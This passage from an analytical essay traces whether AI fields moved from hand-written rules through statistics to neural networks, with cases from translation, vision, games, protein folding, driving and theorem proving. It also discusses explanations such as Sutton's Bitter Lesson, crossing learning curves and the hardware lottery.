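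*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent, gives scores out of 100 on the 2026 test texts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.2, while Microsoft's commercial translation service scored 66.5. Two language models acted as judges, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also got the highest score, 92.6. A different judge gave the leaders lower scores but still put them about 14 points ahead of Microsoft. Tencent's own specialised model, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, still scored 85.6.

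Measures of quality have changed along with the methods, as they did in speech recognition. Wu and colleagues found that older automatic measures could barely rank the leading systems of 2025. On English–Chinese translation, the best of these measures had a rank correlation of 5% with human scores, compared with 23% for the best language-model judge. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the Canadian company Cohere, describes a well-known 2024 test as mostly "solved" and the 2026 test as much harder.

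Translation therefore fits the strong claim if we judge by which method led. The case for a fourth stage is also stronger in translation than in speech recognition, because general language models lead even when translating between languages with plenty of data.

### Image recognition

From the 1960s, most researchers in computer vision tried to describe objects as combinations of simple parts. In early work, Larry Roberts recovered the three-dimensional shapes of blocks from photographs. David Marr, a neuroscientist, proposed in 1982 that a program should find edges first, then visible surfaces and finally solid shapes, as he believed the brain did. Real objects proved too complicated for this approach.

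In the 2000s the leading systems combined hand-designed features with trained classifiers. One successful pedestrian detector of 2005 divided an image into small squares and counted how often brightness changed in each direction within each square. The upright edges of a standing person give a different pattern of counts from the edges of a car. The detector's designers chose what to count, and a program learned from labelled photographs which patterns indicated a pedestrian.

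Deep networks began to dominate the ImageNet competition in 2012. Its training set had about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses for each test image, and it made an error if none was right. AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. By 2015 the best network's error rate was below 4%.

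AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type of network that learns small pattern detectors and applies each one across the whole image. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had trained one in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It misread 5% of about 2,000 test digits, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. Convolutional networks were therefore used commercially on one narrow kind of image before hand-designed features reached their best results on photographs.

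Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a single-layer network of the late 1950s, learned to classify images of simple shapes before Roberts analysed his blocks. Computer vision matches the strong claim only if one ignores when each approach first appeared and counts the trained classifiers of the 2000s as statistical, although many of them did not estimate probabilities. It is also hard to say whether Marr's approach gave the best results of its time, because researchers then had no shared test like ImageNet.

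The leading vision systems in 2026 are large pre-trained networks. Many are vision transformers, introduced in 2020, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Their designers build in even fewer assumptions about images than LeCun did. General multimodal models use similar networks to caption and discuss pictures.

### Chess and Go

Claude Shannon set out the standard design for a chess program in 1950. The program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function. The formula might give nine points for a queen and five for a rook, with adjustments for factors such as the king's safety. The program assumes that the opponent will pick the best reply. If one move leads to +3 or −2, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or 0, the program chooses the second because its worst outcome is better.

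Programmers wrote and refined evaluation functions for chess for more than 60 years. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions per second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025) calls this a landmark for symbolic AI. Learning had already been tried in other games, including checkers, where Arthur Samuel's program improved with practice in the 1950s. A 1995 chess program learned its evaluation function with a neural network but only occasionally beat an ordinary chess program.

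DeepMind's AlphaZero changed this in 2017. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. Its network learned to estimate who was winning and which moves were worth examining. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

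Stockfish's developers responded by adding a small neural network for evaluation in 2020, and in 2024 they released a version without any hand-written evaluation. They kept the fast hand-written search. The strongest engines in 2026 still combine search with a network. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network to play at grandmaster level without searching, but they trained it on scores that Stockfish had produced by searching, and it was weaker than full engines.

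Go programs developed differently. Hand-written evaluation never worked well, because the value of a stone depends on patterns across the whole board. From 2006 the best programs instead played thousands of quick, partly random games from each position and counted how often each side won. AlphaGo added networks trained on human games and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. Its successors learned from self-play alone.

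Neither chess nor Go had a clear statistical stage. Chess programmers used automatic tuning to adjust the weights in their formulas, and Go programs used random sampling, but neither practice amounts to fitting a probability model to recorded data. Both games support the weak claim, though people still write much of the search code.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. One early approach was to model the forces between atoms and search for the shape with the lowest energy. This worked poorly except on small proteins. When the structure of a related protein was known, researchers got better results by using it as a template, much as early speech recognisers compared a new word with stored recordings. Programs of the late 1990s assembled fragments of known structures and ranked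 the results with a mixture of physics and statistics.

Around 2011, a statistical method that compares thousands of related protein sequences from different species to find positions that change together became much more useful. If position 12 tends to carry a positive charge when position 80 carries a negative one, and the charges swap in other species, the two positions probably touch. Enough of these contacts determine the protein's overall fold. People designed the probability model and estimated its parameters from the sequences.

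Neural networks had been used on part of the problem since 1988, when one predicted with 64% accuracy whether each stretch of a protein formed a helix, a strand or neither. They took the lead in predicting the whole structure in 2018 with DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which used a neural network to predict distances between amino acids and a separate procedure to build the shape. AlphaFold 2 predicted atomic positions directly from related sequences. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

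AlphaFold 2 still relied on earlier methods for its input, since separate programs, some of them using hidden Markov models, collected the related sequences. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped much of the hand-designed geometry that AlphaFold 2 used to build the chain, and models of this kind lead in 2026. The order matches the strong claim only roughly, because researchers used physics, templates and statistics side by side for decades, and no purely statistical method ever dominated the field.

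### Driving

A neural network steered a vehicle end to end long before the systems that came to dominate autonomous driving. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon described the network, ALVINN, in a 1989 paper. It took a camera image of 30 by 32 points and readings from a laser range finder, passed them through 29 hidden units and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images. It then drove a van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

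Hand-built systems also drove vehicles. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns's van drove at speed on an empty German motorway using a geometric model of the road. In 1995, Pomerleau himself crossed the United States with a different program, which measured the road's curvature and the car's position in separate steps. The program steered 98% of the way, while people worked the pedals.

Pipelines, which driverless-car engineers call modular systems, became the standard design in the 2000s through a series of races that DARPA organised. One part detects objects, another predicts their movements, and a third plans a path. Stanford University's car won the 2005 race by driving 212 kilometres through the desert in under seven hours. Over the next decade engineers replaced many of the parts with neural networks but kept the divisions between them. Waymo, Google's sister company, developed its driverless taxis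 this way, and by 2025 they had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

End-to-end driving returned in 2016, when engineers at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network to steer from camera images, using about 72 hours of driving. In early 2024 Tesla moved city driving in its driver-assistance software to a single network, which the company said replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Tesla opened a taxi service in Texas in 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

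Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that dividing the system into fixed parts loses information. A detector might pass on "pedestrian, two metres from the kerb" but leave out that the person is looking at a phone. Supporters of modular design reply that engineers can test each part and find which one failed. In late 2025 Waymo described a compromise. It trains the parts together as one network but also has them output explicit objects and road features, and it checks the planned path separately.

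As of 2026, it is unclear whether end-to-end networks will replace pipelines in self-driving cars. Waymo's record is the strongest evidence for keeping explicit parts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because Waymo also uses more sensors, detailed maps and a limited service area. Driving also has no shared measure like the word error rate, since companies drive on different roads and count failures differently. The history of driving supports the weak claim, because networks now do work that programmers used to specify, but it contradicts the strong claim, because learned steering appeared near the beginning, pipelines then dominated, and an end-to-end stage may or may not follow.

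### Theorem proving

Logicians had written down rules of inference before digital computers existed. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs by applying such rules. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. For the next 60 years, researchers improved automatic provers mainly by refining this kind of search.

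From the late 1960s, other researchers built proof checkers, which leave the search for a proof to people. A mathematician writes every step in a formal language, and the checker tests whether the step follows. For example, Lean, a widely used checker, rejects the step from a × b = a × c to b = c unless the proof also shows that a is not zero. A small core program checks the steps, and it is written by hand rather than learned from data.

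Neural networks were first used to help existing theorem provers: in 2016 researchers trained them to choose which known theorems a prover should try to use. By 2020 language models were proposing whole proof steps. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Avigad describes as reinforcement learning on top of Lean, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof generated proofs, Lean checked them, and the ones that passed were used for training.

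Language models can also solve mathematical problems without a proof checker. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems in ordinary mathematical language, and people marked the answers. But people may miss a mistake in a long argument, so it helps that Lean checks every step. In 2026, language models write long formal proofs of research mathematics, and Lean verifies them.

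Theorem proving therefore moved from rules to neural networks without a period when statistical methods led. Rules, its oldest method, are still used to check proofs. The weak claim applies to finding proofs, which systems increasingly learn to do, but not to checking them. A checker that had learned its rules from examples would be less useful, because checking is meant to remove doubt about learned guesses.

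### How the cases compare

The dates in the table are approximate, and the verdict on the strong claim is based on which methods led, not on when each was invented.

| Domain | Leading methods | Early neural example | Position in 2026 | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Rules to about 2000; statistics to 2015; neural translation from 2016 | 1997 | General language models | Supports | Supports |
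| Image recognition | Hand-built models of shape to the 1990s; hand-designed features with trained classifiers to 2011; deep networks from 2012 | Late 1950s; digits in 1989 | Large pre-trained networks | Supports | Mostly supports |
| Chess | Search with hand-written evaluation to 2017; search with a network since | 1995 | Search with a network | Supports, except for search | Contradicts |
| Go | Hand-written patterns to 2006; random playouts to 2015; search with networks since | 1990s | Search with networks | Supports, except for search | Contradicts |
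| Protein structure | Physics and known structures; statistics of related sequences added about 2011; networks from 2018 | 1988 | Successors of AlphaFold 2 | Supports | Partly supports |
| Driving | Hand-written pipelines to about 2010; pipelines of networks since | 1989 | Pipelines and end-to-end networks compete | Supports | Contradicts |
| Theorem proving | Logical rules and search to about 2020; language models with a checker since | 2016 | Language models with a checker | Supports for finding proofs | Contradicts |

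The weak claim holds in every row for at least part of the task. Avigad, a logician who watched neural networks take over fields where symbolic methods had led, gives a similar account. It has two paradigms, the logical and the neural, and most of the table fits that division better than a division into three, because the statistical stage is often missing. The statistical stage is clearest in speech and translation, where large collections of recordings and text existed before neural networks could make full use of them.

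As in speech recognition, the delay before a method took the lead varied widely. Neural translation took the lead about 19 years after the first attempts. Convolutional networks took 23 years to go from recognizing digits to leading in photo recognition, and neural networks for proteins took 30 years to lead. In driving, no method has clearly taken the lead more than 35 years after ALVINN.

### Were the examples chosen because they fit?

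A pattern found in a few famous successes may come from how people picked them. *Artificial Intelligence* tests its rule on computer vision, language processing and machine learning, which it selects as the "most representative" areas. Even its own history of machine learning doesn't fit the rule, because it begins with a neural network, the perceptron, in 1957 and has no rule-based stage. Statistical methods become the mainstream in the 1990s, and deep learning follows.

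Borrowing between fields weakens the evidence further. Translation researchers adopted statistical models from speech recognition, and speech researchers later adopted attention from translation. The two clearest examples of the strong claim are therefore closer to one case than to two independent ones.

Broad labels also make the three stages seem to fit better than they do. "Rules" can cover a grammar, a law of physics and a formula for scoring chess positions, while "statistics" can cover a hidden Markov model and a count of random Go games. With categories this wide, one can find three stages in almost any history. The definitions used for speech recognition are stricter, and only translation fits them without some loosening.

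A fairer test would list capabilities without regard to their histories and then look up how each one developed. The six domains here do not meet that standard either, since all are famous and networks have done well in each. Some less familiar cases suggest what a wider sample would contain.

Dialogue systems were late to move from pipelines to single networks. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) reports that most assistants for tasks such as booking a restaurant were still pipelines, in which separate parts worked out the user's request, kept track of the conversation, chose an action and wrote the reply. Chatbots meant for company were often single networks already, because they had large collections of human conversation to imitate and didn't need to consult a database. General language models have since taken over much of both jobs, which fits the weak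 claim.

In weather forecasting, physical simulations of the atmosphere were the leading method from the 1950s until about 2023, when neural networks began to beat them on most standard measures. No statistical stage came between the two. The networks learned from past weather records that simulations had helped to reconstruct. The main European forecasting centre has run both kinds of model since 2025.

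Predictions from tables of data, such as a bank's loan records, followed a different order again. Methods that combine many small decision trees led throughout the 2010s, while deep networks replaced older methods in vision and speech. In a 2022 comparison, the tree methods still did better on medium-sized tables, and pre-trained networks began to outperform them on small tables only around 2025.

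Many other abilities never left the first stage. Programs calculate payrolls, sort lists and find the shortest route on a map by following exact procedures that people wrote. Learning would add errors to these tasks, which already have a correct method. Histories of AI rarely mention such programs, partly because people tend to stop calling a task AI once ordinary software does it reliably. Since these histories omit many tasks for which written rules worked best, the weak claim is safest when limited to tasks for which nobody knows how to write an adequate procedure.

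## Why one method replaces another

Premise 3 is that a general cause explains the order in which methods replaced one another, and that this cause still operates. Since most domains did not pass through all three stages, the cause only has to explain why systems in so many fields came to learn what people used to write down. The best-known explanation is that computing power kept getting cheaper.

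### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and argues as follows:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a task into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
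3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. Meanwhile, the cost of computation falls exponentially.
5. General methods that can use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake the methods built on human knowledge.

Sutton thinks researchers keep repeating the mistake because they plan as if their computing power will stay the same. If it did, adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available. A program could use both knowledge and computation, but in practice, according to Sutton, the two compete for researchers' time, and hand-built knowledge tends to make programs too complicated to take full advantage of faster computers.

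### Does built-in knowledge level off?

Sutton's examples are speech recognition, chess, Go and computer vision. In speech, Harpy won the American programme of the 1970s with a hand-written grammar and efficient search, although Sutton presents the contest as a victory for statistical methods based on hidden Markov models. The result supports his argument about search but is weak evidence about learning. The 1980s are a better example for him, because statistical recognisers then overtook systems with hand-written knowledge on shared tests.

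Chess is also a mixed case. Deep Blue won through very deep search on special hardware, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. But it also relied on a hand-written evaluation function, and programmers kept improving such functions for another 20 years. Human knowledge worked well alongside search for decades, though the gains from adding more eventually leveled off.

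A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people still built in knowledge but had moved it elsewhere. Some of that knowledge is in the network's design. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image because its designers know that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Learning this from examples would take far more computation.

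People also put knowledge into the training data. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because the signs differ in colour and people can recognise colours under different lighting. More training images might teach a network to do the same, but somebody would have to collect and label them. Brooks considers this as much a way of building in knowledge as programming a colour-correction step. He concludes that researchers should count everything a method requires, including human ingenuity.

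Brooks is right that the work moved, but it also became easier to reuse. The same convolutional design can find faces, cars or tumours, while Hearsay-II's grammar suited only one task. Vision transformers have since dropped part of the built-in assumption that Brooks used as his main example, though they usually need more training images. One reader's comment on Brooks's essay suggests that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong answers without ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly does this, but a hand-written grammar also rules out correct sentences that its writers did not expect.

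### Does computation keep getting cheaper?

Brooks also disputed Sutton's claim about cost. He reported that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. He also cited power as a limit, since the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts and a human brain uses 20. He added that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of the time, which he thought was unsustainable.

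AI companies have nevertheless trained far larger and more capable models since 2019, partly by designing chips for neural networks and partly by buying many more of them. Sutton's prediction has therefore held up better than Brooks's, though partly for a different reason. Sutton relied on computation becoming cheaper per unit, but some of the growth has come from higher spending. That growth depends on how much investors will pay, so it could slow even if chips keep improving.

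Cheaper computation doesn't by itself supply training data. AlphaZero used computing power to generate its own data by playing millions of games against itself, but a speech recogniser can't produce recordings of Swahili conversations that way. Sutton's argument is most convincing for tasks where a program can generate its own examples and check the results, as in games and formal proofs. For speech and translation, researchers also had to wait for large collections of recordings and text.

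### Sutton's doubts about language models

The linguist Kenneth Church proposed a different general cause in 2007. *The Case for Scalable, Data-Driven Theory* (Michael, 2023) recounts that Church pictured language research as a pendulum that swings between data and theory about every 20 years. Data dominated in the 1950s, theory in the 1970s and data again in the 1990s, so theory was due to return in the 2010s. Instead, language research became more data-driven than ever. This favours Sutton's one-way account over Church's cycle, though it is a single observation.

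Michael has another objection to Sutton, who argues that the world is too complex for hand-made theories and that researchers should leave its complexity to learning. Michael considers this too pessimistic, because people need accurate theories of how a system behaves to verify that it is safe for high-risk uses. His objection gives people a reason to keep using a method that scores lower, even if Sutton is right about which methods get the best scores.

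Large language models seem to be the clearest success for Sutton's argument, and many people have cited his essay as a reason to build bigger ones. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether he agreed. Sutton replied that language models use massive computation, but they are also a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

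Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton said researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then switched to methods that scale, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He suspected that people become locked into the knowledge-based approach, but admitted he was speculating. He also considered mathematics a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves.

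The evidence so far is mixed. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and AlphaZero became stronger without them, as Sutton would expect. In mathematics, however, the systems that now write long formal proofs are language models first trained on human text, which fits Patel's view.

Because of this disagreement, forecasters who treat internet text as data can use the bitter lesson to predict that language models will keep winning, while those who treat it as human knowledge can use the lesson to predict that the models will lose. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. That is not enough to support premise 3, which is that the cause still operates.

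### Crossing learning curves

A more precise explanation starts from learning curves, which plot a method's error against the amount of training data. The formulas below use invented numbers for three speech recognisers, each trained on N hours of transcribed recordings:

rule-based error = 20%

statistical error = 12% + 100% / √N

neural error = 4% + 400% / √N

The rule-based system does not learn, so its error stays the same. In the other two formulas, the first term is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the second is the extra error from limited data.

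A shortage of data hurts the statistical system less because people have given it a pronunciation dictionary and a model of how sounds follow one another. Some of the assumptions built into these are wrong, though, and more recordings won't correct them. The neural system has to learn more from the recordings, so it performs much worse than the statistical system when there are few of them, but overtakes it when there are enough.

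| Hours of recordings | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 22% | 44% | Rule-based |
| 400 | 20% | 17% | 24% | Statistical |
| 1,600 | 20% | 14.5% | 14% | Neural |
| 10,000 | 20% | 13% | 8% | Neural |

A crossover point is the amount of data at which one method begins to outperform another. The statistical system passes the rules when 12 + 100/√N = 20, so √N is 12.5 and N is about 156 hours. The neural system passes the statistical one when 4 + 400/√N = 12 + 100/√N, so √N is 37.5 and N is about 1,406 hours.

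The statistical stage therefore lasts while the data grow ninefold. That takes almost ten years if the data grow tenfold every decade, and less than two if they grow tenfold every two years. A field that jumps from 100 hours of data to 10,000 skips the stage and goes straight from rules to neural networks.

Better training methods can also remove the middle stage. If researchers halved the neural system's penalty for scarce data, from 400 to 200, all three curves would meet at 156 hours, and the neural system would lead from there on. The order of stages depends on the task, how quickly data accumulate, and how well people have tuned each method.

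Rule-based systems can also remain more accurate permanently. If the rule-based system had a 3% error, no amount of data would let the neural system beat it, because the neural error never falls below 4%. Payroll programs and proof checkers are extreme cases, since correct rules make no errors on these tasks.

Premise 3 is more plausible as a conditional. If a method that learns more has a lower error in the long run than one that relies on human specification, it will overtake that method as data and computation grow. This would explain why the weak claim held in many domains and why theorem proving, chess and Go had no statistical stage. It does not imply that every field must pass through three stages, or that a field will reach the next crossover.

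### Measured crossovers in translation

Koehn and Knowles measured such curves in machine translation. They trained a neural and a statistical system on English text with Spanish translations, starting with 1/1024 of a collection of about 386 million English words and doubling the amount until they used all of it. With the smallest sample, about 400,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the statistical system 16.4. With 24.1 million words, the neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7, and with all the data it led by 31.1 to 28.4.

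The neural system's early translations were fluent but unrelated to the original. When trained on the smallest sample, it translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish that means roughly "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination".

Koehn and Knowles found that the neural system overtook the statistical one at about 15 million words of training data, but this point depended on what other text the statistical system could use. When they gave it a language model trained on two billion words of extra text, its score on the full collection rose to 30.4, only 0.7 points behind the neural system.

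Unfamiliar text also hurt the neural systems more than the statistical ones. In German–English tests, a neural system trained on medical documents scored 3.9 on legal texts, while a statistical system trained on the same documents scored 10.2. Another neural system, trained on translations of the Koran, rendered a film subtitle meaning "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls."

Two years later, Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that people had blamed neural translation for problems caused by poor tuning. Researchers had trained systems on small collections with settings meant for large ones. Sennrich and Zhang used translated talks in German and English and repeatedly halved the collection, from 3.2 million English words to 100,000. Each neural row in the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

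| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, with settings for large collections | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + general improvements to design and training | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + fewer and shorter word fragments | 12.1 | not tested |
| + fewer words per training step | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + more words and units switched off at random | 15.9 | 33.6 |
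| + other tuning | 16.6 | 32.8 |

The original system had a vocabulary of about 14,000 words and word fragments, many of which appeared too rarely in a small collection for the network to learn them. Cutting the vocabulary to 2,000 shorter fragments helped by giving the network more examples of each.

After all the changes, the neural system was ahead at every size tested, so the crossover had moved from about 15 million words to 100,000 or fewer. Sennrich and Zhang describe a larger shift because they read Koehn and Knowles's chart as showing a crossover above 100 million words. They may have been referring to the statistical system with the extra language model.

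The lead at 100,000 words is small, and both systems translated badly with so little data. Sennrich and Zhang also gave neither system any extra text, which removed one traditional advantage of statistical translation. But the tuned system also led on a second language pair. Trained on about 90,000 Korean sentences with English translations, it scored 10.4, compared with 6.6 for the statistical system and 2.9 for the untuned neural one.

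None of this improvement came from more data, and little came from more computation. People moved the crossover by a factor of at least 150 by working out how to train a network on a small dataset, which supports Brooks's point about human ingenuity. It also means that a crossover measured in one year is a poor guide to the next year's. Speech researchers found this when Google's method of hiding parts of each recording removed most of the hybrids' lead on audiobooks.

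### The hardware lottery

More computation helps a method only if the available computers suit it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's weights, in the 1960s and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks. Yet most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

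Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which mostly carry out instructions one at a time and fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and this work can be split into many small calculations that run at the same time.

Companies developed graphics processors for video games and animation, but the chips also turned out to be good at running neural networks, and researchers began using them for this in the 2000s. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

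Software also influenced which methods researchers used. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers programmed in LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. Hooker argues that rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it suited these languages.

Computation becomes cheaper much faster for some operations than for others, so which general method wins may depend on which chips a large market has already paid for. This hardware lottery complicates Sutton's argument, in which computation is a general resource that becomes cheaper for everyone.

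Dependence on hardware also weakens the evidence from other domains. Deep networks became the leading method for telephone speech recognition, image recognition and translation within about five years, between 2011 and 2016. If all three fields could switch only once the same chips were available, the changes partly share one cause and cannot count as three independent confirmations of a pattern.

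Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds. These models might eventually outperform transformers, the usual design for language models, but they lack efficient hardware.

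These newer examples are harder to judge than neural networks. Capsule networks may have failed because the chips did not suit them, or because they were not much better in the first place. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Researchers can be confident about the neural networks of the 1980s only because suitable chips later appeared.

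### Accepting more errors for a while

Researchers also have to keep developing a new method while it still performs worse than the old one. In the invented example, a neural recogniser trained on 400 hours has an error rate of 24%, while the statistical one has 17%. A laboratory that judged projects by their current error rate would cancel the neural one.

Hervé Bourlard (1995) warned in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* that almost any sufficiently new idea would at first make the leading systems worse, because engineers had tuned those systems for years. He described cases in which researchers had improved recognition by first accepting more errors. In one case, the error rate rose to 130%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors.

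Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan made the case at greater length under the same title, *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1996). Hermansky and Morgan restated it in *Show What You Know* (2003) using a hilly landscape in which height stands for error. Someone who only walks downhill will stop at the bottom of the nearest valley, even if there is a deeper one beyond the next hill. They also reported a complaint that recognisers had become collections of modules that often interfered with one another. Each module had lowered the error rate when engineers added it, but nobody had optimised the whole system.

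Bourlard and Morgan had a stake in this argument because they had been putting neural networks inside hidden Markov models since 1989. They were also right about neural networks, which overtook Gaussian mixtures about 15 years after the article. But a laboratory can't use the argument to decide which methods to keep developing, because most ideas that start out worse than the leading system remain worse.

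The slope of a method's learning curve is a better guide to its future performance than its current error rate. In the invented example, going from 100 to 400 hours of training data cuts the neural error by 20 percentage points and the statistical error by 5. This difference suggests that the neural method will overtake the statistical one, well before it does. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues did similar work in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, where they built a neural hybrid for broadcast news and studied how network size and the amount of training data interacted. Such forecasts assume that the curve keeps its shape.

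### When separate parts should win

When data are scarce, a system of separately built parts often does better than a single network, because people have already supplied some of the structure the network would have to learn. Separate parts can also have an advantage when data are plentiful, if failures must be extremely rare or people can check the intermediate steps.

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) analyses rare failures, starting with the number of examples needed to check a system. Both researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a tester who knows nothing about how it works inside needs on the order of a billion examples to confirm that it is that reliable. Training it would probably take far more.

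Now suppose that engineers divide the system into parts, and that a dangerous failure happens only if several things go wrong together. For example, a camera and a radar might both have to miss the same car. If the failures are roughly independent, the engineers can test each part separately and multiply the results:

P(all fail) ≤ c × P(part 1 fails) × c × P(part 2 fails) × c × P(part 3 fails)

The number c allows for some dependence between the parts, and c = 1 covers complete independence. With c = 1.1 and three parts that each fail once in a million cases, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula implies that about 23 million examples without a failure in any part would establish this limit with 99% confidence. Testing the system as a whole to the same standard would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

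The result depends heavily on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one car in a million. If their failures are independent, both miss the same car once in a trillion cases. But if heavy rain or an unusual vehicle affects both, so that the radar also fails in a tenth of the cases where the camera does, they fail together once in 10 million cases, which is 100,000 times as often. To measure this dependence directly, engineers would have to wait for joint failures, which are so rare that they were trying to avoid waiting for them.

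Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the system almost never fails while all its parts are working. Their example of such a failure is a sudden tyre explosion. A supporter of end-to-end driving would add cases in which every part does its job but none passes on a detail that matters.

Training all parts of a system together can also make learning harder. Glasmachers (2017) tested this in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* with a tiny network that had to copy one of ten symbols from input to output through a narrow middle layer. One such network was easy to train, but each additional one stacked on top multiplied the training time by about ten. With a stack of five, eight of ten runs failed to finish within a billion training steps.

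He then stacked the same modules on a network that could already learn to read handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy. With two extra modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits. With four, none of the layers learned anything.

In another experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves across a small grid. One part of its network learned to predict the result of each move, and another learned to choose moves. When Glasmachers trained the two parts together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other runs, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Choosing good moves required accurate predictions, which the network could learn only if its moves explored the grid. Each part learned without difficulty when trained separately.

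Glasmachers calls his tasks somewhat contrived and says he has no general replacement for end-to-end training. His stacked modules also lacked shortcut connections, which carry signals past some layers and let engineers train networks hundreds of layers deep. The experiments are therefore evidence that joint training can fail, but they do not show that it usually fails in large modern systems. They also give engineers a reason to train parts separately before joining them, as engineers now do when they connect a speech encoder to a language model.

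*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies how many examples a learner needs when a program applies the same unknown rule again and again. It proves that the number does not grow with the length of the calculation if the learner sees the result of every step, but can grow in proportion to the length if the learner sees only the final answer.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that some tasks really are this hard for every end-to-end learner. For those tasks, the number of examples must be at least on the order of

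d × T / ε

where d measures the variety of possible rules, T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate one will accept. A calculation of 100 steps then needs about ten times as many examples as one of 10 steps. For some simple rules, learning from final answers alone would also take an impractical amount of computation, even though learning from single steps is easy.

End-to-end learning can also have the advantage. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task in which the first step depends on an unknown rule, but the final answer is the same whatever the rule is. An end-to-end learner needs no examples, while a learner that has to master the first step may need a great many. People can similarly waste effort by making a system learn details that don't affect the result.

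These proofs cover the number of examples but not the effort of labelling the steps, which varies greatly between fields. Lean can check each step of a formal proof automatically. In language, even experts disagree about the steps. Michael describes a well-known collection of sentences labelled for meaning, whose annotators agreed about 90% of the time, so it could not be used to confirm that any program was more than 90% accurate. Annotators agreed more often when given broader categories of word meaning, but these categories removed distinctions that a program would need to translate into Chinese or Korean. Driving falls in between, since people can label cars and pedestrians fairly reliably but would struggle to list everything about a pedestrian that matters to a driver.

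## What has been predicted, and how well

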